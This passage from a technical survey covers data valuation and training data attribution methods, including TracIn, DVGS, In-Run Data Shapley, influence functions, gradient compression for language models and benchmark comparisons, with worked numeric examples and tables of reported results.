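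The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Once the loss has levelled off, the gradients are tiny and add little to the score. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final one did. In an image classifier, the 30th checkpoint found relatively more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th found relatively more mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learns different classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

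The main test of TracIn used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers gave 10% of the photographs the wrong label that a correctly trained model scored highest, then trained a new model and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. This self-influence is the learning rate times the squared length of the example's gradient, summed over checkpoints. Mislabelled examples should score high because the model has to memorise them. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, while the top 20% for influence functions and for representer points each contained less than 50%.

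That is good evidence that TracIn finds errors but weaker evidence that it measures contribution, because self-influence doesn't use a validation set and so can't show whether an example helps the model on other examples.

### Training on the validation set instead

Evans, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation with Gradient Similarity*, propose a method, DVGS, in which the model never trains on the data under valuation:

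1. Start a model from random parameters and draw a batch from the validation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on that batch.
3. Compute the gradient of every training example at the same parameters, and take its cosine with the validation batch's gradient.
4. Move the parameters against the validation batch's gradient.
5. Repeat, then average each example's cosines over all the steps, and over several random starts if there is time.

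DVGS is based on the assumption that an example is useful if its loss rises and falls with the validation loss as the parameters change. Comparing the two losses at every parameter setting is infeasible, so DVGS compares their gradients along the path that leads to low validation loss. Evans and colleagues chose cosine similarity because gradient lengths can differ greatly between early and late training, which would otherwise give some steps far more weight than others.

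The makeup of the validation set can distort the scores. If nearly all the validation patients are healthy, the validation gradient mostly pushes the model towards predicting good health, so a correctly labelled patient with heart disease looks harmful. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting the classes equally.

The DVGS tests used three datasets, with wrong labels on 20% of the training examples. One task was to predict income from census records and another was to predict whether a blog post gets comments, each with 1,000 training and 400 validation examples. The third dataset was 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 2,000 for validation. The table shows the chance that a mislabelled example gets a lower value than a correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DVRL trains a second model, by reinforcement learning, to pick useful examples.

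| Data | DVGS | DVRL | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Blog posts | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.84 | not run | not run |

In the first of these experiments, DVGS took 1.3 minutes, DVRL 9.9, leave-one-out 33 and Data Shapley 515.

Data Shapley was better than DVGS at finding the most valuable examples, because deleting its top-rated examples did more damage. Evans and colleagues suggest that the examples most similar to the validation set need not be the most useful, whereas the least similar are probably errors. A record can have a cosine near 1 even if it repeats what the model has already learned from many others.

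Another test of DVGS used a database of over 700,000 measurements of how cells' gene activity responds to drugs and other interventions. Biologists usually judge the quality of such data by how well repeated measurements agree. How closely the DVGS values matched this standard check depended on the validation set. When the validation set came from measurements that did well on the check, the values had a correlation of about 0.84 with it. When the validation set came from the whole database, the correlation was about −0.05, yet filtering by these values gave better models of the whole database than filtering by the standard check.

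Evans and colleagues don't claim that DVGS meets the Shapley axioms, and they advise users to treat the values as a ranking. A buyer would need some other rule to turn that ranking into payments.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Pruthi and colleagues could divide the predicted fall in loss among the examples in a batch, but they saw no obvious way to divide the actual fall. The Shapley value is a rule for this kind of division. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* applies it by treating each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a coalition S is the fall in validation loss that the step would have produced, starting from the run's actual parameters, if it had used only the gradients of S. (The paper uses the change in loss instead, so helpful examples have negative values there.) Because Shapley values are additive, an example's value for the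 whole run is the sum of its values for the steps.

To first order, the utility of S is η times the sum of v · g(z) over the examples in S. Adding z therefore changes the utility by η × v · g(z), regardless of which examples are already in S. The Shapley value averages this change over all the orders in which examples could join, so it is also η × v · g(z), the same credit that TracIn assigns. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values would be identical too, because semivalues differ only when examples interact, and the first-order approximation leaves out interactions.

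A second-order approximation brings some of them back. It uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as each parameter moves. With G for the sum of the batch's gradients, the value of z for one step becomes

η × v · g(z) − (η² / 2) × g(z) · H G

In the two-parameter example, H is the identity matrix and G is (3, 2). The credits become 0.555, 0.275 and −0.095, which add up to the true fall of 0.735. The formula splits the joint effect of each pair of examples equally between them, as the Shapley value splits a joint bonus between two hospitals.

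The new term also lowers the credit of similar examples. If the batch contained a second copy of the example with gradient (3, 0), each copy would get 0.51 instead of 0.555, while its first-order credit would stay at 0.6. The reduction is small because one step barely changes the model, and it applies only to copies in the same batch.

Computing a separate gradient for each example would make training far slower. The paper avoids this with a shortcut that it calls the ghost dot-product. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example consists of every product of an entry of a (the layer's input) and an entry of b (the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output). The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

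(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this shortcut takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. Training computes a and b for every example anyway, and the valuator gets them for the validation examples by adding those examples to the same pass. Computing first-order values adds almost nothing to training time, and computing second-order values roughly doubles it. Both are more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

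The paper's experiments trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with copyrighted material removed. A full run took about four days on one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. In one experiment, about 16% of the texts in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) had negative second-order values. A model retrained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Removing texts identified by influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

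When the validation data was a mathematical text, arXiv papers received a far larger share of the total value than their share of the Pile. Values also changed during training. General web pages had positive values in the first few steps, then negative ones, and ended near zero. The paper attributes this to general text teaching the basics of language, which the model soon no longer needs to learn.

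In a third experiment, GPT-4 rewrote a training text to varying degrees, and each rewritten version served as validation data. The table gives the original text's average rank among about 320,000 training texts. BM25 is a standard measure of word overlap.

| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley (second-order) | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
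| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

The paper concludes that rights holders should be compensated even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks only weakly support this, because an original ranked 142nd helped more than almost any other text but could still have a tiny share of the total credit.

In-Run Data Shapley also requires the valuator to have the validation data before training starts. If that data arrives later, the valuator can approximate the values from saved checkpoints, but this again raises the problem of choosing which checkpoints to use.

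### What later steps do to a credit

A credit measures an example's effect at the training step that used it. If the run had skipped the example, every later step would have started from different parameters, and the other examples might have made up for most of the missing effect. Suppose a step shifts one parameter, and each later step pulls it back by a tenth of the remaining distance. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the shift is left. The example still gets full credit, although the final model would have been almost the same without it.

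Credits also depend on the order of the data. The heart disease classifier's first step, on a patient who scored 1 for age and 2 for blood pressure, lowered the loss for that kind of patient by 0.117. A step on a second patient with an identical record would lower it by only 0.090 more, because the first step already reduced the model's error on that record. If the validation patient were identical to them, swapping the two records would swap their credits. Data Shapley would average over both orders, but In-Run Data Shapley does so only within a batch. Pruthi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the checkpoint method ignores the order, which changes from run to run anyway.

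Some methods follow an example's effect to the end of the run. SGD-influence starts from the shift that the example caused at step s, then applies the pull of each later step in turn:

η × v · (I − ηH) … (I − ηH) g(z)

Here v comes from the final model and I is the identity matrix. The product has one factor for each step after s, and H is the Hessian of that step's training loss. The learning rate can also differ from step to step. In the example of the shrinking shift, each factor is 0.9.

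*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested these estimates by removing an example from one step, finishing the run and measuring the difference. It found that the main fault was an assumption about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. SGD-influence assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly against the gradient. Almost all large models instead train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The paper derived a version of SGD-influence for AdamW, and the table shows the rank correlation of both versions with the measured differences.

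| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even the corrected formula does badly at higher learning rates, because each step then strays further from the straight-line approximation. Errors also build up over the remaining training steps, so estimates are worst for examples used early in training. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley have the same mismatch if users apply their SGD formulas to a model trained with AdamW. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* defends SGD as a workable proxy for the related optimiser Adam, but the correlations for Llama 3.2 suggest that the loss of accuracy can be large.

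### Influence functions: correcting for curvature

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects without following the run at all. Koh and Liang start from a model that has finished training, so that its parameters minimise the average training loss. Removing example z from n training examples shifts the minimum slightly. To first order, the validation loss rises by

(1/n) × v · H⁻¹ g(z)

where H is now the Hessian of the average training loss. A positive number means that the example was helping.

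The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain each parameter. Suppose the three examples from the first table belong to a finished training set of 100, and the training loss has curvature 5 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Dividing v = (2, 1) by the curvature gives (0.4, 1), and the dot products become 1.2, 1.4 and 0.6. Removing any one of the three examples would therefore raise the validation loss by 0.012, 0.014 or 0.006, respectively. The example with gradient (3, 0) no longer has the highest value because it affects only the first parameter, which the other examples already constrain strongly. The example with gradient (−1, 1) now has a positive value because its harmful effect through the first parameter is smaller than its helpful effect through the second.

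Koh and Liang show the same effect in a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. For one test image of a 7, the formula without the Hessian makes every training 7 helpful and every training 1 harmful, because no pixel has a negative value. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful. They also predicted the effect of removing each of the 500 most influential examples from the training data of a simple digit classifier, and the predictions closely matched the results of retraining without each one.

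The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but large neural networks meet neither condition. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and removing a provider's whole dataset is often a large change. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term for groups of examples, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

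Computing the Hessian is the other obstacle. For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang calculate only its product with a given gradient instead of writing it out, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. That makes influence functions usable on moderately sized networks, but a valuator must still compare the result with the gradient of every training example.

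### Compressing gradients for language models

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one example's gradient takes 16 gigabytes at the usual reduced precision, so a million examples would need 16 petabytes. Recomputing the gradients for each new question isn't practical either. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that each recomputation costs about as much as training on all the data once, often more than $1 million for a large language model.

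The usual answer is random projection. The valuator multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix P that reduces it to k numbers, perhaps a few thousand, then stores the short version and computes influence from that:

(P v) · (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g(z))

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that randomly projecting n gradients to k dimensions roughly preserves the distances between them if k is large enough, and the required k grows only with the logarithm of n. The projection also shrinks the Hessian to k × k, which is small enough to invert. The lemma doesn't fully guarantee that projection preserves the influence scores, because they also involve the inverse Hessian, so researchers rely on experiments to show that it does.

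*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a neural network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients. It compresses those gradients by projection, then applies an older formula that estimates leave-one-out effects well in logistic regression. The formula gives little weight to an example that the model already predicts with near certainty. Because training is random, TRAK averages its scores over a few trained models.

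Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a common test of such methods. The tester trains 100 to 500 models on random subsets of the data and predicts each model's output on a test case by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Because the predictions are sums of individual scores, a method could do well on the LDS and still misjudge groups of examples that interact strongly.

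By this measure, TRAK matched datamodels, a method that fits scores directly to the outputs of models trained on thousands of subsets, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. The largest language model in the TRAK paper had 300 million parameters. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with over a billion, it ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Storing the full matrix P that projects the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take about 128 terabytes.

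LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, shrinks the projection matrix by using the same structure as the ghost dot-product. Since a layer's gradient is made of products of entries of a and b, LoGra projects a and b separately and multiplies the short results. It never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices for the same model take up about 1 gigabyte. Choe and colleagues scored a sample of 1 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, and compared LoGra with EKFAC, an influence method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer and doesn't store gradients.

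| | EKFAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Processor memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Pairs of training and test examples scored per second | 12 | 79,004 |

Scoring 256 outputs with EKFAC would take about 11,300 hours on one A100, or $45,000 at the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote. LoGra's one-off pass over the data would take about 59 hours at the speed they measured and cost under $250, and storage would cost about $2.50 a day at the price they give. In tests on small models, which they could retrain up to 1,800 times, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EKFAC and clearly more accurate than TRAK and plain gradient dot products.

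At this scale, plain influence scores often ranked outliers with very large gradients highest. Choe and colleagues therefore divided each score by a measure of the example's influence on itself, for much the same reason that Evans and colleagues used cosines. The top results then often resembled the model's output in topic or wording, although matches were worse for the weakest model. Resemblance is a loose check because, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out, a training text can score highly by sharing a feature with the output that only tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) attributes some of the errors to redundant and distracting text, and improves the results by scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores in a document.

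*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) compresses gradients with less computation. Many entries in a single example's gradient are zero, and even a random selection of entries keeps much of the useful information. GraSS keeps such a selection and then applies a projection that is also mostly zeros, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the selection instead of the size of the model. FactGraSS, a version for large models, does the same to a and b before multiplying them. The table compares these methods with TRAK's fast projection for the first two models and with LoGra for GPT-2.

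| Model | Earlier method: LDS | Time | GraSS or FactGraSS: LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.475 | 82 s | 0.455 | 0.4 s |
| Music generator | 0.401 | 270 s | 0.341 | 2.7 s |
| GPT-2 small | 0.234 | 22 s | 0.236 | 6.3 s |

The faster method loses some accuracy on the music model and none on GPT-2. But an LDS of 0.24 is low for either method, so the scores only weakly predict how GPT-2's outputs change when its training data changes.

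On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, FactGraSS compressed about 74,000 tokens per second, compared with LoGra's 27,000. But computing, compressing and saving the gradients together sped up by only about 18%, from 7,400 to 8,700 tokens per second, because most of the time now goes into computing the gradients, which better compression can't speed up. Llama 3's training data had about 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times the sample that these papers scored. At the speed and prices that Choe and colleagues report, one pass over all of it would take nearly 900,000 processor hours, cost about $3.5 million and fill more than 50 petabytes of disk.

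## What do the scores measure in practice, and how stable are they?

Nobody can look up the true value of a training example, so researchers judge a valuation method by how useful its scores are for some task. The usual tests assume that providers are honest and that any faults in their data are accidental.

### The standard tests

The most common test is whether a method can find labels that the tester has flipped. The result is easy to interpret because the tester knows which labels are wrong. But a method can pass by separating errors from sound examples even if it ranks the sound ones badly, and a buyer mostly pays for sound examples.

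A second test removes or adds data in order of value. If the values are good, removing the highest-valued examples first should lower accuracy quickly, and adding the lowest-valued first should raise it slowly. The test depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't show whether their sizes are right. Squaring a set of positive values would leave the result unchanged, but a buyer who paid in proportion to them would pay very different amounts.

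The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does use the sizes of the scores, because it adds them up across examples, but it is noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two sources of noise. Retraining on the same subset gives a different output each time, and many attribution methods have randomness of their own, such as TRAK's random projections. Testers usually reduce the second kind by averaging several independent runs of the method. The first kind is harder to remove because the tester uses the same retrained models for every test case, so one unlucky training run can affect many test cases, and adding more doesn't average the error away. A low LDS, like GPT-2's, may partly reflect noise in the retrained models.

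### Results on a common benchmark

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on the first two kinds of test. The researchers used logistic regression with 1,000 training examples in their main experiments and repeated each experiment 50 times. To find faulty examples, they split the values into two clusters and flagged the examples in the lower one.

Data-OOB trains many models on random samples of the data and scores each example by how well the models that didn't train on it predict its label. LAVA scores an example by its effect on a measure of distance between the training and validation data. AME trains models on random subsets and uses regression to estimate how much each example affects their performance.

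In the table, − means no better than random values, + means better and ++ means much better.

| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy inputs | Removing the best first | Adding the worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | − | − | + | + |
| Data Shapley | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Beta Shapley | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data Banzhaf | − | − | + | + |
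| AME | − | − | ++ | + |
| Influence | − | − | + | + |
| LAVA | − | ++ | + | + |
| DVRL | + | − | + | ++ |
| Data-OOB | ++ | + | − | ++ |

No method was best on every test. Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels. On a particle-physics dataset with 20% of labels flipped, its F1 was 0.65, against 0.53 for nearest-neighbour Shapley and 0.29 for random values. But when the researchers removed its highest-valued examples first, accuracy often fell more slowly than when they removed examples at random. This may be because an example whose label is easy to predict from the others is probably correct and probably redundant. The Shapley methods performed best overall, though Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were the slowest.

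The benchmark provides little evidence about gradient similarity. Jiang and colleagues classify LAVA and influence as gradient methods, but they estimated influence by training 1,000 models, and LAVA doesn't train a model. TracIn, a gradient-similarity method, isn't among the eleven methods tested.

*LossVal* (Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues, 2024) ran the same kinds of test with small neural networks on six classification datasets and six regression datasets, where the model predicts a number. Its own method, also called LossVal, gives every example a weight in the training loss and adjusts the weights by gradient descent along with the model. The table shows F1 scores averaged over noise levels from 5% to 20%. The overall columns average the tests for wrong labels, noisy inputs and a mixture of the two.

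| Method | Wrong labels, classification | Noisy inputs, classification | Overall, classification | Overall, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LossVal | 0.544 | 0.204 | 0.373 | 0.358 |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 0.355 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.132 |
| LAVA | 0.099 | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.265 |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 | 0.186 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| DVRL | 0.226 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.221 |
| Data Shapley | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.002 |
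| Data Banzhaf | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.002 |

At these noise levels, flagging half the examples at random would give an average F1 of about 0.19. Data Shapley was therefore hardly better than guessing on classification, and on regression the methods that retrain many models detected almost none of the noisy examples. LossVal leads partly because Wibiral and colleagues tuned its learning rate but used the benchmark's standard settings for the other methods.

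The LossVal paper's most realistic experiment showed no clear benefit from any method. Each method valued existing car crash tests, a second model learned to predict the value of a new test from its set-up, and the predictions determined which tests to add. The crash model's error was 0.234 before any data was added and 0.237 after tests were added at random. The best method, AME, brought it to 0.231, and LossVal gave 0.242 or 0.244 depending on how long it trained. The standard errors were between 0.007 and 0.010, so these differences could easily be chance. The paper's discussion nevertheless credits LossVal with the best performance on this task.

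For language models, the most direct comparison comes from Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on subsets chosen by Data Shapley and by other methods, including influence functions and TracIn. On two of the three tasks, Data Shapley's subsets outperformed those of several methods that ignore interactions between examples, including influence functions. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven quality of the data in those tasks.

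### Random variation between training runs

Most of the experiments that established Data Shapley used logistic regression, which gives nearly the same model every time, whereas neural networks vary with the random seed. Wang and Jia valued CIFAR-10 photographs five times, changing only the random seed of the training runs. The average rank correlation between the five sets of values was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and about 0.038 for the Shapley value. Fewer than 10% of the examples in the top half of one Shapley ranking were in the top half of all five, compared with about 6% if the rankings were unrelated. The values of mislabelled photographs also overlapped heavily with those of correctly labelled ones.

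The obvious remedy is to define utility as a model's expected performance and estimate it by training several models on each coalition, but this multiplies an already large cost. Wang and Jia instead looked for the semivalue whose ranking is the hardest for noise to overturn. Suppose that example i adds at least τ more than example j, on average, to coalitions of every size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the ranking of such a pair. To get the total, square the error in each coalition's score, add up the squares and take the square root. For n examples, the margins are:

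- Leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley: τ × (n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k)), where k runs from 0 to n − 2 and C(n − 2, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n − 2 examples
- Banzhaf: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue

With ten examples, the margins are τ, 5.8τ and 16τ. There are 1,024 coalitions, so if every coalition's score is off by the same amount, the Euclidean norm of the errors is 32 times that amount. The rankings are therefore guaranteed not to change for errors of up to 0.03τ per score for leave-one-out, 0.18τ for Shapley and 0.5τ for Banzhaf. With 1,000 examples, the Banzhaf limit is still 0.5τ, but the other two are practically zero.

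The guarantee differs so much because it covers the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Leave-one-out depends on a handful of scores, and the Shapley value gives a lot of weight to each of the few very small and very large coalitions. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so an error in one score matters no more than the same error in another. Training noise isn't chosen to do the most damage, so the theorem probably exaggerates the Banzhaf value's practical advantage.

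Even so, the Banzhaf rankings were far more stable in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with an average correlation of 0.856. But a stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate, since ranking the photographs by file name would also be perfectly stable. So Wang and Jia also tested how well the values can be used to find mislabelled examples when the models are neural networks. They flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples as mislabelled, so guessing would score about 0.10.

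| Data | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Advertising clicks | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Banzhaf beat Shapley on eight datasets, including the four largest, lost on four and tied on one. Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf as the best overall, but Shapley has a slightly higher average. In another test, they trained a network on examples drawn in proportion to their values. Banzhaf had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 datasets, although the gain over unweighted training was usually only one to three percentage points.

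Jiang and colleagues found Banzhaf no better than random at detecting wrong labels, but they tested it on logistic regression, where its robustness to training noise is of little use, and with only 1,000 trained models. The case for Banzhaf therefore depends on whether training is noisy and how many models the valuator can train.

Gradient methods avoid the problem in one sense, because they describe a single run. *f-INE* (2025), which treats influence under training randomness as a statistical testing problem, notes that some applications need values for one specific run. But the conclusions can still change from run to run. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested gradient attribution in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. With identical settings and three random seeds, gradient direction identified the relevant rollouts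 better than chance on the second and third seeds, and gradient length did so on the first and third. None of the three runs met the study's preset criterion for success, which required direction to clearly beat both chance and length.

### Changes in the validation set

Validation data may be noisy, for example because a hospital adds random noise to its patients' measurements to protect their privacy. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added this kind of noise to validation inputs but left the training data and the labels unchanged. They used nearest-neighbour Shapley values with K = 5, which have no training randomness. The noise systematically moved the values towards zero, lowered their average and left fewer of them positive, both on synthetic data and on six real datasets, including credit card defaults and newsgroup posts.

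The three-record example with K = 1, where the values from nearest to farthest were 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, shows how this can happen. Suppose noise moves the validation patient slightly, so that the second record, which has the wrong diagnosis, becomes the nearest. The first record's value drops from 5/6 to 1/3, the second's drops from −1/6 to −2/3, and the third's stays at 1/3. The values now add up to 0 instead of 1 because the classifier gets this patient wrong. The total always matches the model's score, so noise that makes the model misjudge validation patients must lower the average value.

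Shen and colleagues found that the effect of noise depends on where the validation example lies. Near the boundary between two classes, noise mixes positive and negative contributions, which cancel and leave values close to zero. Far from the boundary, noise leaves the prediction unchanged but changes which neighbours get credit for it. In a test with two validation examples, noise removed about 700 positive values when both examples were far from the boundary, and about 500 or 300 when at least one was near it.

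One proposed correction rescales the contributions from the two kinds of validation example separately, then shifts all the values until the right share of them is positive. It brought the noisy values much closer to the originals. But the rescaling factors and the right share both come from the valuation on clean data, and anyone who has that valuation can use it directly. The correction would help in practice only if factors and a share taken from another clean dataset also worked for this one.

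The contents of a validation set can also change the result even when the set is clean, as they did when Evans and colleagues valued the gene-activity data.

### When the model sees the example

Large language models often see each training text only once, so a text's effect depends on what comes after it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text on quantum computing. The text keeps its influence on the final model if no similar texts follow, but it hardly matters if many do, because they teach the model much the same thing.

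They measure this with the same quantity that SGD-influence estimates, the change in the final validation loss if one step had left the example out. Their contribution is a way to compute it for large models. Each example gets a vector e(z), and its influence is the dot product of e(z) with the final model's validation gradient. The valuator computes the vectors backwards from the end of the run:

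e(z) = η g(z) − η Σ [g(z′) · g(z)] e(z′)

The sum runs over all examples z′ in later steps, and the formula uses a constant learning rate η for simplicity. An example in the last step has no later examples, so its vector is η g(z). An earlier example loses influence for each later example with a similar gradient.

Suppose two identical records both have the gradient (1, 1), the learning rate is 0.1 and the final validation gradient is (2, 1). One record is used in the last step, where its vector is (0.1, 0.1) and its influence is 0.3. The other is used one step earlier, where its vector is (0.08, 0.08) and its influence is 0.24. Influence functions would give both records the same score because they use only the final model.

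Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of the Pile. Average influence was very briefly high at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. The late rise fits the formula, because fewer examples come after the late ones to dilute their influence.

A separate experiment supported the pattern by choosing training batches according to the cosine similarity of their gradients to the validation gradient. Choosing batches this way only in the two high-influence periods, which together made up less than half of the run, worked about as well as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the gain.

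Scores that depend on training order are useful for saving computation but awkward for payment. Two providers could submit identical texts and earn different amounts because a random shuffle put one provider's texts near the end. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) also notes that it is hard to bound how much a single example could affect TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley scores, because they depend on the run and on the other data.

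### Choosing the best subset

A buyer who can afford only k examples might choose the k with the highest Data Shapley values. Studies disagree about whether this works. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why it can fail even when the values are exact.

In a simple example, there are three providers and a validation set drawn equally from three groups of patients. The model handles a group correctly if its training data includes that group. In the first scenario, each provider has data on a different group. In the second, providers 1 and 2 have data on the same two groups, and provider 3 has data on the third.

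| Training data | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Provider 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Provider 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every provider has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. A buyer who can afford two providers can pick any pair in the first scenario but should avoid pairing providers 1 and 2 in the second, and the buyer cannot tell from the values which scenario applies.

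The problem is general because a utility function for n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, and the Shapley calculation reduces them to n. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of Shapley values and any two different subsets, one utility function with those values makes the first subset at least as good, and another makes the second subset better. A rule that uses only the values therefore can't reliably tell which subset is better. Its worst-case success rates in the two situations add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss. The result also holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

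A coin toss is the limit only if the utility function could be anything, and real ones are more regular. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions under which picking the highest values gives the best subset. One is that the data contains k good examples and the rest are bad, in the sense that replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score. Picking the top k then finds the good ones. The other is that the utility has the form

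V(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples in S)

where f never decreases. Each example has a fixed weight, and a set with a higher total weight never scores lower. This holds, for instance, for some classifiers in which every training example casts a weighted vote, if the utility is whether they get one particular validation example right. It generally fails for accuracy over many validation examples, because each one gives the training examples different weights.

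Wang and colleagues estimated Data Shapley values from 40,000 trained models and compared subsets chosen using those values with 50,000 random ones. On clean data, the Data Shapley subsets were about as good as the average random subset, sometimes worse, and far below the best one. When the researchers flipped many of the labels, the Data Shapley subsets matched or beat the best random subset. These tests measured accuracy on the same validation data used to compute the values, which if anything should have favored Data Shapley.

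They also suggest a check that needs no further training. The valuator fits a function of the form above to the scores it has already collected, and a close fit suggests that selection will work. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, closer fits went with better selection, but when the fit was poor, the result was hard to predict. Comparing fits between datasets from different fields is less reliable.

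Tian and colleagues accept the criticism and change how the values are used. Accuracy is an average over validation examples, so a valuator can compute a separate set of Shapley values for each example without training more models. In the second scenario, providers 1 and 2 are each worth 1/2 for each of the first two patient groups and nothing for the third, while provider 3 is worth 1 for the third group and nothing for the others. Averaging these values gives every provider 1/3 and loses the differences between groups.

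Their method, NASH, keeps the values separate. For each validation example, it adds up the values of the training examples chosen so far and applies a curve that flattens as the total grows:

score = Σ −exp(−λ × total for that validation example)

It then repeatedly adds whichever training example raises this score most. If we set λ = 1 and use patient groups in place of validation examples, providers 1 and 2 score −1.74 and providers 1 and 3 score −1.58, so the method picks 1 and 3, the better pair. In the first scenario, all pairs score the same, as they should.

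NASH did better than Data Shapley and the other methods at every subset size in the main experiments, on both clean and noisy data. Once the values had been computed, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples for a validation set of 5,000 took about 53 seconds. The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example that ever helps with a particular validation example never hurts with that same example, which Tian and colleagues found to be mostly true. NASH selects examples but doesn't price them, so a buyer would still need another rule to decide what to pay each provider.

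### What a value is relative to

A record's data value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric, the validation set and the rest of the training data. The choice of algorithm can matter a lot. For example, rankings of the UK health centres under logistic regression and nearest neighbours agreed only weakly.

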